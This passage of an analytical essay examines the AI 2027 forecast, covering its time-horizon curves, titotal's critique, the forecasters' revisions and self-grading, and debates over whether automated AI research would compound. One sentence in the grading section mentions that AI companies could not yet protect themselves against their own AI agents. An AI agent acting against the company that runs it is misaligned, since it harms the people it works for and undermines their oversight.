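| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's requirement) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland's requirement) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
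| 1,000 years | 22.9 | 103 | 41 |
| Infinite | Infinitely many | Never | 45 |

The two curves are nearly identical for the first year, but they reach a ten-year horizon three years apart. Acceleration also makes the disagreement about the requirement matter much less. Lifland's requirement is about eighty times Jurkovic's, which delays the superhuman coder by more than two years on the steady curve but only eight months on the accelerating one. Someone confident in the accelerating curve can therefore predict an early date even if they are very unsure what a superhuman coder requires.

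### The critique of June 2025

The critic titotal, a computational physicist, examined the forecast's code in June 2025 and found all of its several reasons for expecting acceleration weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if older models waited longer for release, the time between training old and new models was longer than the time between their release dates, so true progress was slower than the graph suggested. Another was the recent speed-up in METR's data, which could equally be a one-time jump or the start of a faster but steady trend.

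The forecast also suggested that going from a week-long task to a year-long one takes fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. The critic doubted this, particularly for language models, because they learn from examples and have far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. None of the forecast's reasons explained why each doubling should take exactly 10% less time than the one before. The original model used a fixed 10%, with no uncertainty, and Lifland later called this part of the model "crude".

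The curve reaches infinity after 45 months whether the model starts with tasks of a nanosecond or of 15 minutes, because the starting horizon does not appear in the formula. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the forecast's simulation. The median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still in 2026. The forecast was therefore far too insensitive to its starting point, while small changes to the 10% figure could move the date a great deal.

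The forecast also fitted the past badly. It assumed that AI was already speeding up research by a factor of about 1.1 and would help much more by the time the superhuman coder arrived. The code joined these two values with a smooth curve. When titotal extended the curve back to 2022, the factor fell to about 0.6, which would mean that AI had slowed research down, and progress in 2025 came out about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own guess was that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The error also bent the accelerating curve so sharply that it missed METR's earlier measurements.

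For the preferred method, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which put saturation between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement rather than this result. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The forecasters said the curve had informed their choices, but a reader who saw it in the write-up would reasonably have thought that the simulation used it directly.

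Even the graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the forecasting model. Its caption gave each doubling time as 15% shorter than the last, instead of 10%. Its first version also left out the two oldest AI models in METR's data, and including them would have made the fit look worse. Lifland compared the graph with real simulation runs and agreed that it was not representative.

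To show how little could be concluded from the data, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with METR's measurements and a plausible story, and endorsed none of them.

| Story behind the curve | Jurkovic's requirement met | Lifland's requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The forecast's accelerating curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
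| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues steadily | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

The most useful part of the critique is that eleven data points are too few to decide between a date in 2026 and one in the 2030s. Even if the forecasters correct every mistake in the code, that choice has to rest on an argument about how AI learns.

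### What the forecasters conceded and defended

Lifland replied within days, for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, apologized for the graph and dropped the argument about release delays. They also agreed that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. But they maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and that nobody had published a better forecast.

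By then Lifland had revised the model without announcing it. The new version put the median arrival dates from the two methods in 2029 and 2030 and allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. It still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

In its full response in December 2025, the group traced the poor fit with the past largely to the way the code filled in the research speed-up. Fixing this alone made the median nine months later. With corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, Lifland's median under the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The corrected accelerating curve matched past horizons much better, though AI Futures Project admitted this was luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication.

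The forecasters moved further from their critic on the main point. They wrote that, for two reasons, they should have given acceleration more than a 45% chance.

One argument is that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. If such an AI is possible, a finite amount of progress must take the horizon from minutes to infinity, which steady doubling cannot do. Lifland tested the idea by imagining human coders sped up a hundredfold. If they can make a hundred independent attempts at a task and recognize a success, a chance of about 2% per attempt is enough to succeed more than 80% of the time. He thought such coders would probably have an infinite horizon, though luck and dependence between attempts left some doubt.

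The other reason is that very long projects depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. These skills help throughout a project and carry over to others, whereas getting from one-minute to two-minute tasks means learning many unrelated facts and tricks. One improvement in planning could therefore lengthen the horizon a great deal.

The first argument shows that growth must eventually accelerate if someone builds an AI better than people at tasks of every length, but it doesn't show when. The horizon could double steadily until it reached ten years and only then accelerate, too late to affect when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland thinks such a sudden change is unlikely, and his second argument is the better reason to expect early acceleration. In it, he judged from his own coding experience that acceleration would become substantial somewhere between tasks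 that take weeks and tasks that take months.

In the comments, titotal supported the objection with an extreme example. On the accelerating curve, the horizon goes from a thousand working years to ten thousand in about five weeks, even without counting any speedup from AI doing the research. Neither the available computing power nor the number of researchers changes much in five weeks, so it is unclear what would cause the jump. The forecasters would have to answer that a slightly better planner is better at projects of every length. That may be true, but nobody has observed it. The example is also far beyond the ten-year horizon that even Lifland required, so the forecast could still be right if the curve is wrong at that point.

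The forecasters replied to the nanosecond example that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable the AI is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to a later date. This is a sensible way to use the curve, but it means that the starting horizon and the first doubling time have to be chosen together, whereas the original code allowed them to be chosen separately.

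### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with its *AI Futures Model*, which covers the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence in one simulation. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

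Lifland told AXRP that the original model wrongly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast from then on. An AI that would have doubled the pace of progress in 2025 would achieve less in 2028, because researchers will already have made the easiest improvements. In the new model, each improvement requires more research effort than the last.

The revised model also makes the horizon depend on effective compute instead of the calendar date. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by an allowance for better algorithms and data. Lifland expects spending and staff to grow more slowly in the 2030s because companies won't be able to keep multiplying them. If AI has not automated coding by then, each further doubling of the horizon takes much longer, which gives the forecast a long tail of late dates.

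The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that its company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It is less demanding than the superhuman coder, which must match a workforce with thirty copies of every human programmer, each working thirty times as fast.

Lifland now put the chance of acceleration at about 90%, with a wide range for its strength. To choose a value, he estimated how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing a jump from one to four hours with one from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied 30% less. The model's median is 8%.

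Small differences in this number have large effects on the forecast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and effective compute grows steadily, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months when each doubling is 10% easier than the last, after 56 months at 8%, after 90 months at 5% and after more than 37 years at 1%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reported that changing this setting could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's author doubted that anyone could estimate the number precisely, because time horizon is too poorly defined, and thought direct estimates of how much AI helps researchers would narrow the range more.

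The forecasters came to a similar view. In an August 2026 update, AI Futures Project wrote that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". One was that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive and gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at the AI companies work with AI than without it.

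The simplest version of this method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 would add less than four months, so this method depends much less than the old one on knowing exactly what the AI must be able to do.

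The arrival date depends more on the starting value for uplift. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from METR's later trial with programmers. Starting there would delay the Automated Coder by about two years, to the spring of 2030. His doubling time also draws on surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. METR's first trial showed that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The forecasters reply that a constant bias would hardly affect the growth rate, which is right unless the bias has grown with enthusiasm for the tools.

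The remaining method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecasters would expect of a company that had just automated coding. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking because he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards the answer they already believed. Brendan Halstead, a newer member of the group, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

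### How the dates moved

The forecasters' dates are easy to misread because the milestone has changed along with the date. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note to AI 2027 saying that 2027 had not been their median forecast. In January 2026, after newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct them. Lifland told AXRP that journalists had also mistaken his dates for Kokotajlo's because the model's website showed Lifland's settings first.

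The two forecasters' medians for each milestone were as follows.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Larsen's median for strong AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 between April and November 2025, according to the joint essay in Asterisk.

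The gap between the median dates for two milestones is not necessarily the median time between them. In Lifland's forecasts from early 2026, the median date for an AI as good as top experts at nearly everything was about three years after his median for the Automated Coder, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The time until the Automated Coder and the time from then until the second milestone both have a long tail of slow outcomes, which makes the median of the total longer than the sum of the two medians.

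The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, chiefly that new models had kept to the faster horizon trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Changing that requirement after seeing a good model is reasonable if the model's performance is evidence about what an Automated Coder needs, but the change also shows how loosely the requirement was set.

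The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly due to AI. They reckoned this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario.

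For its November dates, the group assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. It adopted this assumption in August 2026, after noticing that some members had allowed for government intervention and others had not. A delay caused by regulation would therefore not count against the new forecast, whereas the critics regard regulation as one of the main reasons to expect slow change.

### Grading the scenario

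In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each of the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened. In February 2026, they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's climb from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. Before counting any help from AI, they expected progress to be slower than that, because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

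Grouping the predictions by subject gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, with more data and without some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025.

The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well. Its estimate that China's best models would be about six months behind was also close, since the gap was seven months on one index of benchmark scores. The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize computing power, but the forecasters saw no sign of that. Their worst numerical error was in predicting how much the American public would be thinking about AI. They also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic were as secure as the scenario had assumed, because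 the companies could not yet protect themselves against their own AI agents.

The forecasters graded themselves, on predictions they had chosen. Even so, 70% to 90% of the predicted pace is a good result for a detailed story about a fast-moving field. Most other people expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found this was true of expert forecasters of world events, AI researchers and the public. Only the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much.

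Accurate forecasts of capabilities do not prove the dates right, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who agree about future benchmark scores can still disagree about when AI will match humans, if they differ on how much the scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the forecasters on this point, so they could accept most of the grades without changing their view.

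METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, allows a more direct check on the curves. The horizon at 50% success had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Over those twenty months, METR's old trend of doubling every seven months would have raised it to about 7 hours, doubling every 4.5 months to 22 hours, and the accelerating curve to 48 hours, even without any help from AI.

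The result is therefore much closer to the forecast's steady curve than to its accelerating one, and far above the trend that METR had fitted to the years since 2019. All the mid-2026 dates in titotal's table have passed without a superhuman coder. But METR also found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is faster than on the steady curve but slower than the roughly 2.5 months expected by now on the accelerating one. Because the old and new tasks differ, it is unclear from the measured horizon of 27 hours whether progress is accelerating mildly or moved once to a faster pace.

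Steady doubling every 3.6 months would not produce a superhuman coder in 2027 either. In 2025 the horizon at 50% success was about four times the horizon at 80%. If that ratio still holds, public models would meet Jurkovic's requirement of a month and a half in mid-2028 and Lifland's of ten years in the spring of 2030. Companies' unreleased models would meet them somewhat earlier. The forecasters' new date of 2027 therefore relies on their estimate that AI is already speeding up research and will do so increasingly, and much less on the horizon trend they began with.

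### Whether to write dated scenarios at all

Narayanan declined to give Kokotajlo a rival scenario because human choices leave too many futures open. That objection would apply even if the dates were well calculated. A detailed story can make one future seem much more likely than it is, and make the choices that lead to it look like events that simply happen.

Kokotajlo's own record gives this some support. His 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* described the coming years one at a time. The critics said it was accurate about the technology but not about the effects on society, and Kokotajlo conceded the point. The grades for AI 2027 show a milder version of the same pattern. Coding was roughly on schedule, but the Chinese government and the American public reacted less than expected. The scenario depends most on its social predictions in 2028 and afterwards, when armies and governments have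 to hand power to AI within a couple of years.

The critic titotal objected that people were basing life decisions on a weak model attached to a compelling story. titotal declined to propose another model and advised people to make plans that would work however AI turns out. The forecasters replied that people cannot avoid betting on a date. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, must weigh the cost of years of study now against earnings over a career. People who ignore AI are in effect assuming that it will take decades, while those who avoid every long commitment are assuming that it may come soon. The forecasters wrote that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

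That is a good argument for making estimates, but it does not show that a complicated model improves them. A commenter on titotal's critique suspected that the authors had tuned the settings until the graphs matched their intuitions. Lifland admitted that he had probably done so to some extent. He added that the work had also changed their minds, and that Kokotajlo had moved his median back to 2028 largely because of the model. The model therefore did more than illustrate opinions they already held. Its later corrections were also useful, and critics could find the errors only because the group had published its code.

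The forecasters complain in turn that a view without dates is hard to test. Nobody can count critics' mistakes, as titotal counted those of AI 2027, if the critics never say what they expect to see and when. The forecasters offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed with the entries. Titotal's entry, *Slopworld*, was a concrete story, but titotal said it was not a forecast.

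This is less true of Narayanan and Kapoor than it sounds, since one can predict limits without writing a scenario. In the Asterisk essay, they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. They also signed a nearer prediction, that in early 2029 the world will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. The forecasters signed it too, though they agreed "only barely", so it did not distinguish the two sides when the essay appeared. The forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is much harder to reconcile with that prediction, so the two sides can be compared in early 2029.

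## Whether automated AI research would compound

In AI 2027, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes nine months. For that to happen, each improvement in AI has to speed up the search for the next one. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained why they thought "takeoff", their word for the period between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, could plausibly last about a year even if the company gained no extra computing power along the way.

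### A century of research in a year

The forecast divides takeoff into three steps. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, and how many times faster AI would make the research at the beginning and end of the step. They assumed the speed would rise exponentially in between.

If people alone would need *H* years for a step and the speed-up rises from *a* to *b* during it, the step takes *H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*) years. Getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take people alone four years, and the speed-up rises from 5 to 25, so the step takes 4 × 0.16 / 1.61, or about 0.4 years. The forecast's median is slightly lower because it includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

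| Step | Speed-up at start and end | Human-only time, median (80% interval) | Calendar time, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 5 to 25 | 4 years (1.5–10), unless no time is needed | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 25 to 250 | 19 years (2.3–380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 250 to 2,000 | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 0.16 years |

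The median estimates for human-only research add up to 118 years. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the scenario. The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100. FutureSearch forecasters expected the first step to take about half a year and the second about a year.

Most of the compression comes from the later speed-ups. If AI never made research more than 25 times faster, the same human-only times would shrink to about five years in total. So a company could automate its research very successfully and still fall well short of the scenario's pace if the gains stopped compounding.

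The forecast's intervals, though very wide, leave out uncertainty about the speed-ups. Kokotajlo and Lifland varied the human-only times in their simulation but kept the speed-ups fixed, even though they put the speed-up of 25 somewhere between 8 and 139. They listed this as a limitation of the simulation.

The forecasters estimated the human-only times largely by judgement. For the first step, they considered what a superhuman coder might lack. If it only needed new training exercises, people could build them in about two years. If the training also needed far more computing power, or if research required a new scientific idea, they guessed about five years. They gave the need for a new idea a 30% chance, partly because checking whether code works is much easier than checking whether research matters.

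For the second step, the forecasters assumed that progress gets harder as research accumulates. They estimated that building an AI as good as a company's median researcher would take 10 years' worth of human research, and that matching the best researcher would take 5 more, a 1.5-fold increase in the total. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the best human by twice the gap between the median and the best, with gaps measured as ratios. The total therefore has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which adds about 19 years' worth of human research.

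The result is sensitive to that estimate of five years. If people needed ten years to get from the median researcher to the best, they would need 60 years for the next step instead of 19. At the forecast's speed-ups, 60 years of work would still take only about 11 months. So if the forecasters are right about the speed-ups, they could badly underestimate how hard research is and this step would still take less than a year longer than they predicted.

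### Where the factor of 25 comes from

In the 2025 debate on Bankless, Kokotajlo summarized how the forecasters had estimated how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up research. They polled researchers on how much slower their work would go with less computing power. They treated an AI workforce that thinks 30 times faster as a company that runs 30 times faster but has a thirtieth of the computing power for each unit of work, so they multiplied 30 by the slowdown the poll implied.

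This calculation gives only about 7. The written forecast gets from there to 26 with three more factors.

| Change to the company | Effect on research speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | × 7 | A poll of six people, adjusted |
| There are 30 times as many workers | × 3 (1.5–6) | Ideas about what the extra workers could do |
| All of them are as good as the best | × 2.5 (1.25–5) | A survey of eight people, adjusted |
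| They are nearly all copies of each other | × 0.25 to 0.95 | A guess |
| All four together | × 26 (8–139) | |

The first factor relies on an informal Slack poll of AI safety researchers. The median respondent expected to work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power, and answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because they thought that researchers at the leading companies depend more on computing power. They then estimated that a thirtieth of the computing power would mean 22% of the speed, and 22% of 30 is about 7.

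To their credit, they made this adjustment even though it worked against their own conclusion. Extrapolating from the unadjusted 60% would give a first factor of about 14 and a total above 50. The most pessimistic answer would give a first factor of about 3 and a total of roughly 10, and the most optimistic would give 30 and about 110. The forecast's central number could therefore vary roughly elevenfold depending on which of six people one believes.

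For the third factor, the forecasters asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Because real companies already have some excellent researchers, the forecasters used the square root of this figure, 2.5.

The forecasters checked their total of 26 against an earlier survey of five current and former employees of AI companies. The five imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, and on average expected AI progress to go about five times faster. The forecasters doubled this because they were counting only software progress, then multiplied it by the same 2.5 for talent, which gave 24. The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both totals include that 2.5 and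 small groups of people from the same circles supplied most of the other inputs.

A third method, which lists every way AI researchers could save time and multiplies the savings, gave a speed-up of 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and set it aside. But they had used the same method to get the speed-up of 5 for the superhuman coder, where it gave 5.8. They acknowledged that if the method overshoots so badly for AI researchers, it may well overshoot for coders too.

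The two largest speed-ups are extrapolations from the survey of eight. Respondents thought that research taste alone (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) would make a company of the best researchers 3.25 times faster than one of median researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps beyond the best human, so the forecasters multiplied 25 by 3.25², or about 10, to get 250. They multiplied that by 8 for superintelligence. No survey could check these two estimates, because no human has worked at either level.

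### Amdahl's law

The most common objection is that research consists of many tasks, and the ones AI cannot speed up will hold back the rest. Narayanan made the general point on Bankless, using the internet as an example. People once expected it to make knowledge work ten times more productive, because anyone could look up a fact without going to the library. But looking things up was only one step, and other steps became the bottleneck.

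Amdahl's law makes this precise. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If 90% of AI research runs 30 times faster, research as a whole runs about 7.7 times faster. At 99%, it runs about 23 times faster. To reach the forecast's 25-fold speedup, AI would have to make 99.3% of the work 30 times faster. A 250-fold speedup would be impossible at that rate, because even fully automated research would run only 30 times faster.

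These limits would lengthen the forecast's takeoff from about a year to more than 15 years if the speed-up stopped at 7.7 times, and to a little over five years if it stopped at 23 times. Both durations are based on the forecast's own estimates of how long the work would take humans without AI.

Amdahl's law limits the speedup even more if only coding is automated. Narayanan estimated in his July 2026 keynote that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI research had the same proportions and coding became 100 times faster, research would speed up by a factor of only about 1.5.

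Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that bottlenecks exist, so they expect coding to become about 100 times faster but research only five times faster. Their main reply is that Amdahl's law assumes the work stays the same. Suppose an AI is no faster at running experiments, which take up half of researchers' time, but is far better at choosing them. Research could then go much more than twice as fast, because the company would need fewer experiments to learn the same amount.

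They apply similar reasoning to the superhuman coder. A company divides its computing power among several teams because a single team would often leave the chips idle while it wrote code. If code were ready almost instantly, the company could give all its chips to the most important project for a while. AI coders could also check each experiment for bugs before it starts, find ways to test ideas on a smaller scale, and stop a run as soon as the result was clear.

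This is a good answer to anyone who infers a limit on the speed of AI research from how researchers spend their time today, but it works better for the later steps than for the first. An AI with excellent research taste could make most experiments unnecessary, whereas a superhuman coder may have no better taste than the people it works for and can cut only a limited amount of waste. Whether research speeds up far more than a few-fold therefore depends on how quickly AI acquires taste, which is much harder to measure than coding ability.

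### Scarce computing power

Some economists of AI point to a more specific bottleneck, the supply of chips for experiments. Researchers have to test new AI methods in experiments, which require chips. An AI company can copy its automated researchers as often as it likes, but all the copies have to share the same chips, and new chips take a long time to manufacture. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this argument in 2025 at the research group Epoch AI.

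How much extra labour can speed up research depends on how well it can replace computing power, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits the speed of research, however much labour is added. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same chips. It uses economists' standard formula and assumes that, at the outset, 1% more computing power speeds up research by 0.4% and 1% more labour by 0.6%.

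| Elasticity | 30 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 375 | None |
| 1 | 7.7 | 63 | None |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 15 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The last row is Amdahl's law with 40% of the work left at its old speed. The forecasters estimated that 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, would make research about 21 times faster, before counting any improvement in talent. Under the table's assumptions, getting that speedup from 900 times the labour corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.85. This implies that computing power sets a limit, though a high one, so the forecasters are closer to the sceptics on this point than one might expect. A modest drop in the elasticity, from 0.85 to 0.5, would rule out their scenario unless the AIs also had much better research taste.

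The polls in the forecast offer a little evidence about which row is right. The six researchers who expected to fall to 60% of their speed with a tenth of the computing power expected to gain only 18% from ten times as much. With an elasticity of 1, the gain would have been 67%. Losing a lot from less computing power while gaining little from more suggests an elasticity below 1, and these two answers fit a value of about 0.6. But a larger Twitter poll found gains towards the upper end of a range from 20% to 100%, and people's guesses about their own productivity are weak evidence.

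Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research will keep producing gains. Economists summarize the returns to research with a number, *r*, which is how many times AI's research ability doubles when the total amount of research doubles. With a fixed supply of chips, each doubling of the total takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and the explosion fizzles out if *r* is below 1.

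| Estimate of *r* | Whose estimate | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | 13% |
| 2 | Tom Davidson, 2022 | 50% |
| 1.2 | Davidson, more recently | 87% |
| 1 or less | Erdil and Barnett, after allowing for experiments and data | 100% or more |

Davidson studies how quickly AI could automate research, and his work was the starting point for much of the forecasters' own. Erdil and Barnett argue that even if *r* starts above 1, it will fall below 1 before AI has made software ten times more efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that *r* falls as AI gets closer to the limits of what is possible, but they think those limits are very distant. They consider the limit in a model from Epoch AI, 10,000 times today's software efficiency, far too low, while Davidson's default limit is a trillion times.

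The gap between 4 and 1.2 comes mostly from a disagreement about how to measure an improvement in software. Davidson looks mainly at how much less computing power a modern method needs to match an old result. The forecasters also want to count how much computing power an old method would need to match a modern result, which can be an enormous amount. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who they say could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, but the forecasters think the adjustment should be larger.

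They are right that a measure based only on reproducing old results with less compute misses something. But a correction that could be infinite is hard to put into a model, and they chose the size of theirs by intuition. The estimates in the table fall on both sides of the threshold, and all come from people who have studied the question closely, so confidence in either a rapid explosion or a fizzle seems premature.

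Erdil and Barnett also argued that research needs such a wide range of abilities that AI might automate it only after most ordinary work. The forecasters replied that AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research first, have plenty of data about it and do nearly all of it on computers. Coding was among the first jobs that AI changed substantially, which supports the forecasters on this point.

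The other argument is that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in workers' productivity, while most of the rest comes from giving workers more equipment. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of AI's economic value may come from outside research. But they think research will still bring a huge rise in AI's abilities within a short time, which is all the scenario needs at this stage.

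### Popular ideas and gradual automation

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of AI papers had been doubling in less than two years, but that it was unclear how much progress this represented. The field tends to herd around popular ideas. For decades, most researchers neglected neural networks, the technology behind all of today's leading models. More recently, one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade despite well-known weaknesses.

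More papers might even make this worse. Johan Chu and James Evans, who study science, analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. AI systems that multiplied the number of papers could entrench established methods instead of replacing them. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor added that AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms.

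Alexander, replying briefly for the AI Futures Project, agreed that conformity could slow AI research, as it could anything else, but noted that the critics themselves described the field as moving very fast. His reply is fair but limited. The citation study is about scientists competing for attention in journals, and a company that tests ideas on its own chips does not need to persuade reviewers. The herding argument would be stronger if it were about the AIs themselves, because hundreds of thousands of copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. The forecasters included a penalty for this, which they called a wild guess.

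The critics also argue that AI development already relies heavily on AI. They therefore expect automation's role to keep growing gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agreed but denied that this helps their case. Growth in the forecasters' models is also continuous, even as it accelerates, and he argued that continuous growth can still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

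He is right that gradual change can be fast, so the absence of a sudden moment doesn't favour either side. As the table shows, they should be arguing about the value of *r* instead. Whether *r* is 1.2 or 0.8, automation would increase a little at a time, and the first few doublings would look almost the same from the outside. It would take several doublings to see clearly whether they were getting shorter or longer.

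Alexander also argued that the critics' usual reasons for delay barely apply inside an AI company. Hospitals and courts are slow to adopt new tools because of regulation, liability and the need to train staff. An AI company faces little regulation, has unusually skilled users and can start using a new model as soon as it works. This seems correct, so the critics cannot rely only on their evidence of slow adoption elsewhere and need an argument about research itself.

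### The forecasters' current view of takeoff

The model that replaced the original forecasts in December 2025 treats coding and research taste separately. Lifland explained why on AXRP. He recalled that if AI made coding instantaneous but researchers' taste and computing power stayed the same, research in the model would go perhaps 15 times faster at most. Better taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so a company whose taste is five times better learns five times as much from the same chips. The forecasters therefore expect a very fast takeoff to come mostly from taste.

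In the model's simplest form, the answer depends on two numbers, both measured in powers of ten. *M* is how much research effort grows, through better taste, for each tenfold gain in software efficiency. β is how much the total amount of research has to grow to produce that gain. Progress accelerates if *M* is greater than β, so the ratio *M*/β corresponds to *r*. If *M* were 2 and β were 1.5, for example, each doubling of total research would take about 80% as long as the last.

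The forecasters estimate β from the history of AI progress. For *M*, they combine surveys of how much researchers differ in taste with evidence of how quickly AI has moved from average to top human performance in other fields. Lifland called taste the most important thing to measure and said nobody had publicly studied how fast AI was improving at it. In August 2026, early results from an unpublished test led him to raise his estimate of *M* slightly. The new model is an improvement because it makes clearer what would have to be true, but its most important number is still close to a guess.

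The overall effect was a slower forecast takeoff. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, his median time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, and he gave about a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten. The original estimate was one year. Part of the difference is that the Automated Coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, so more progress is needed to get from it to superintelligence.

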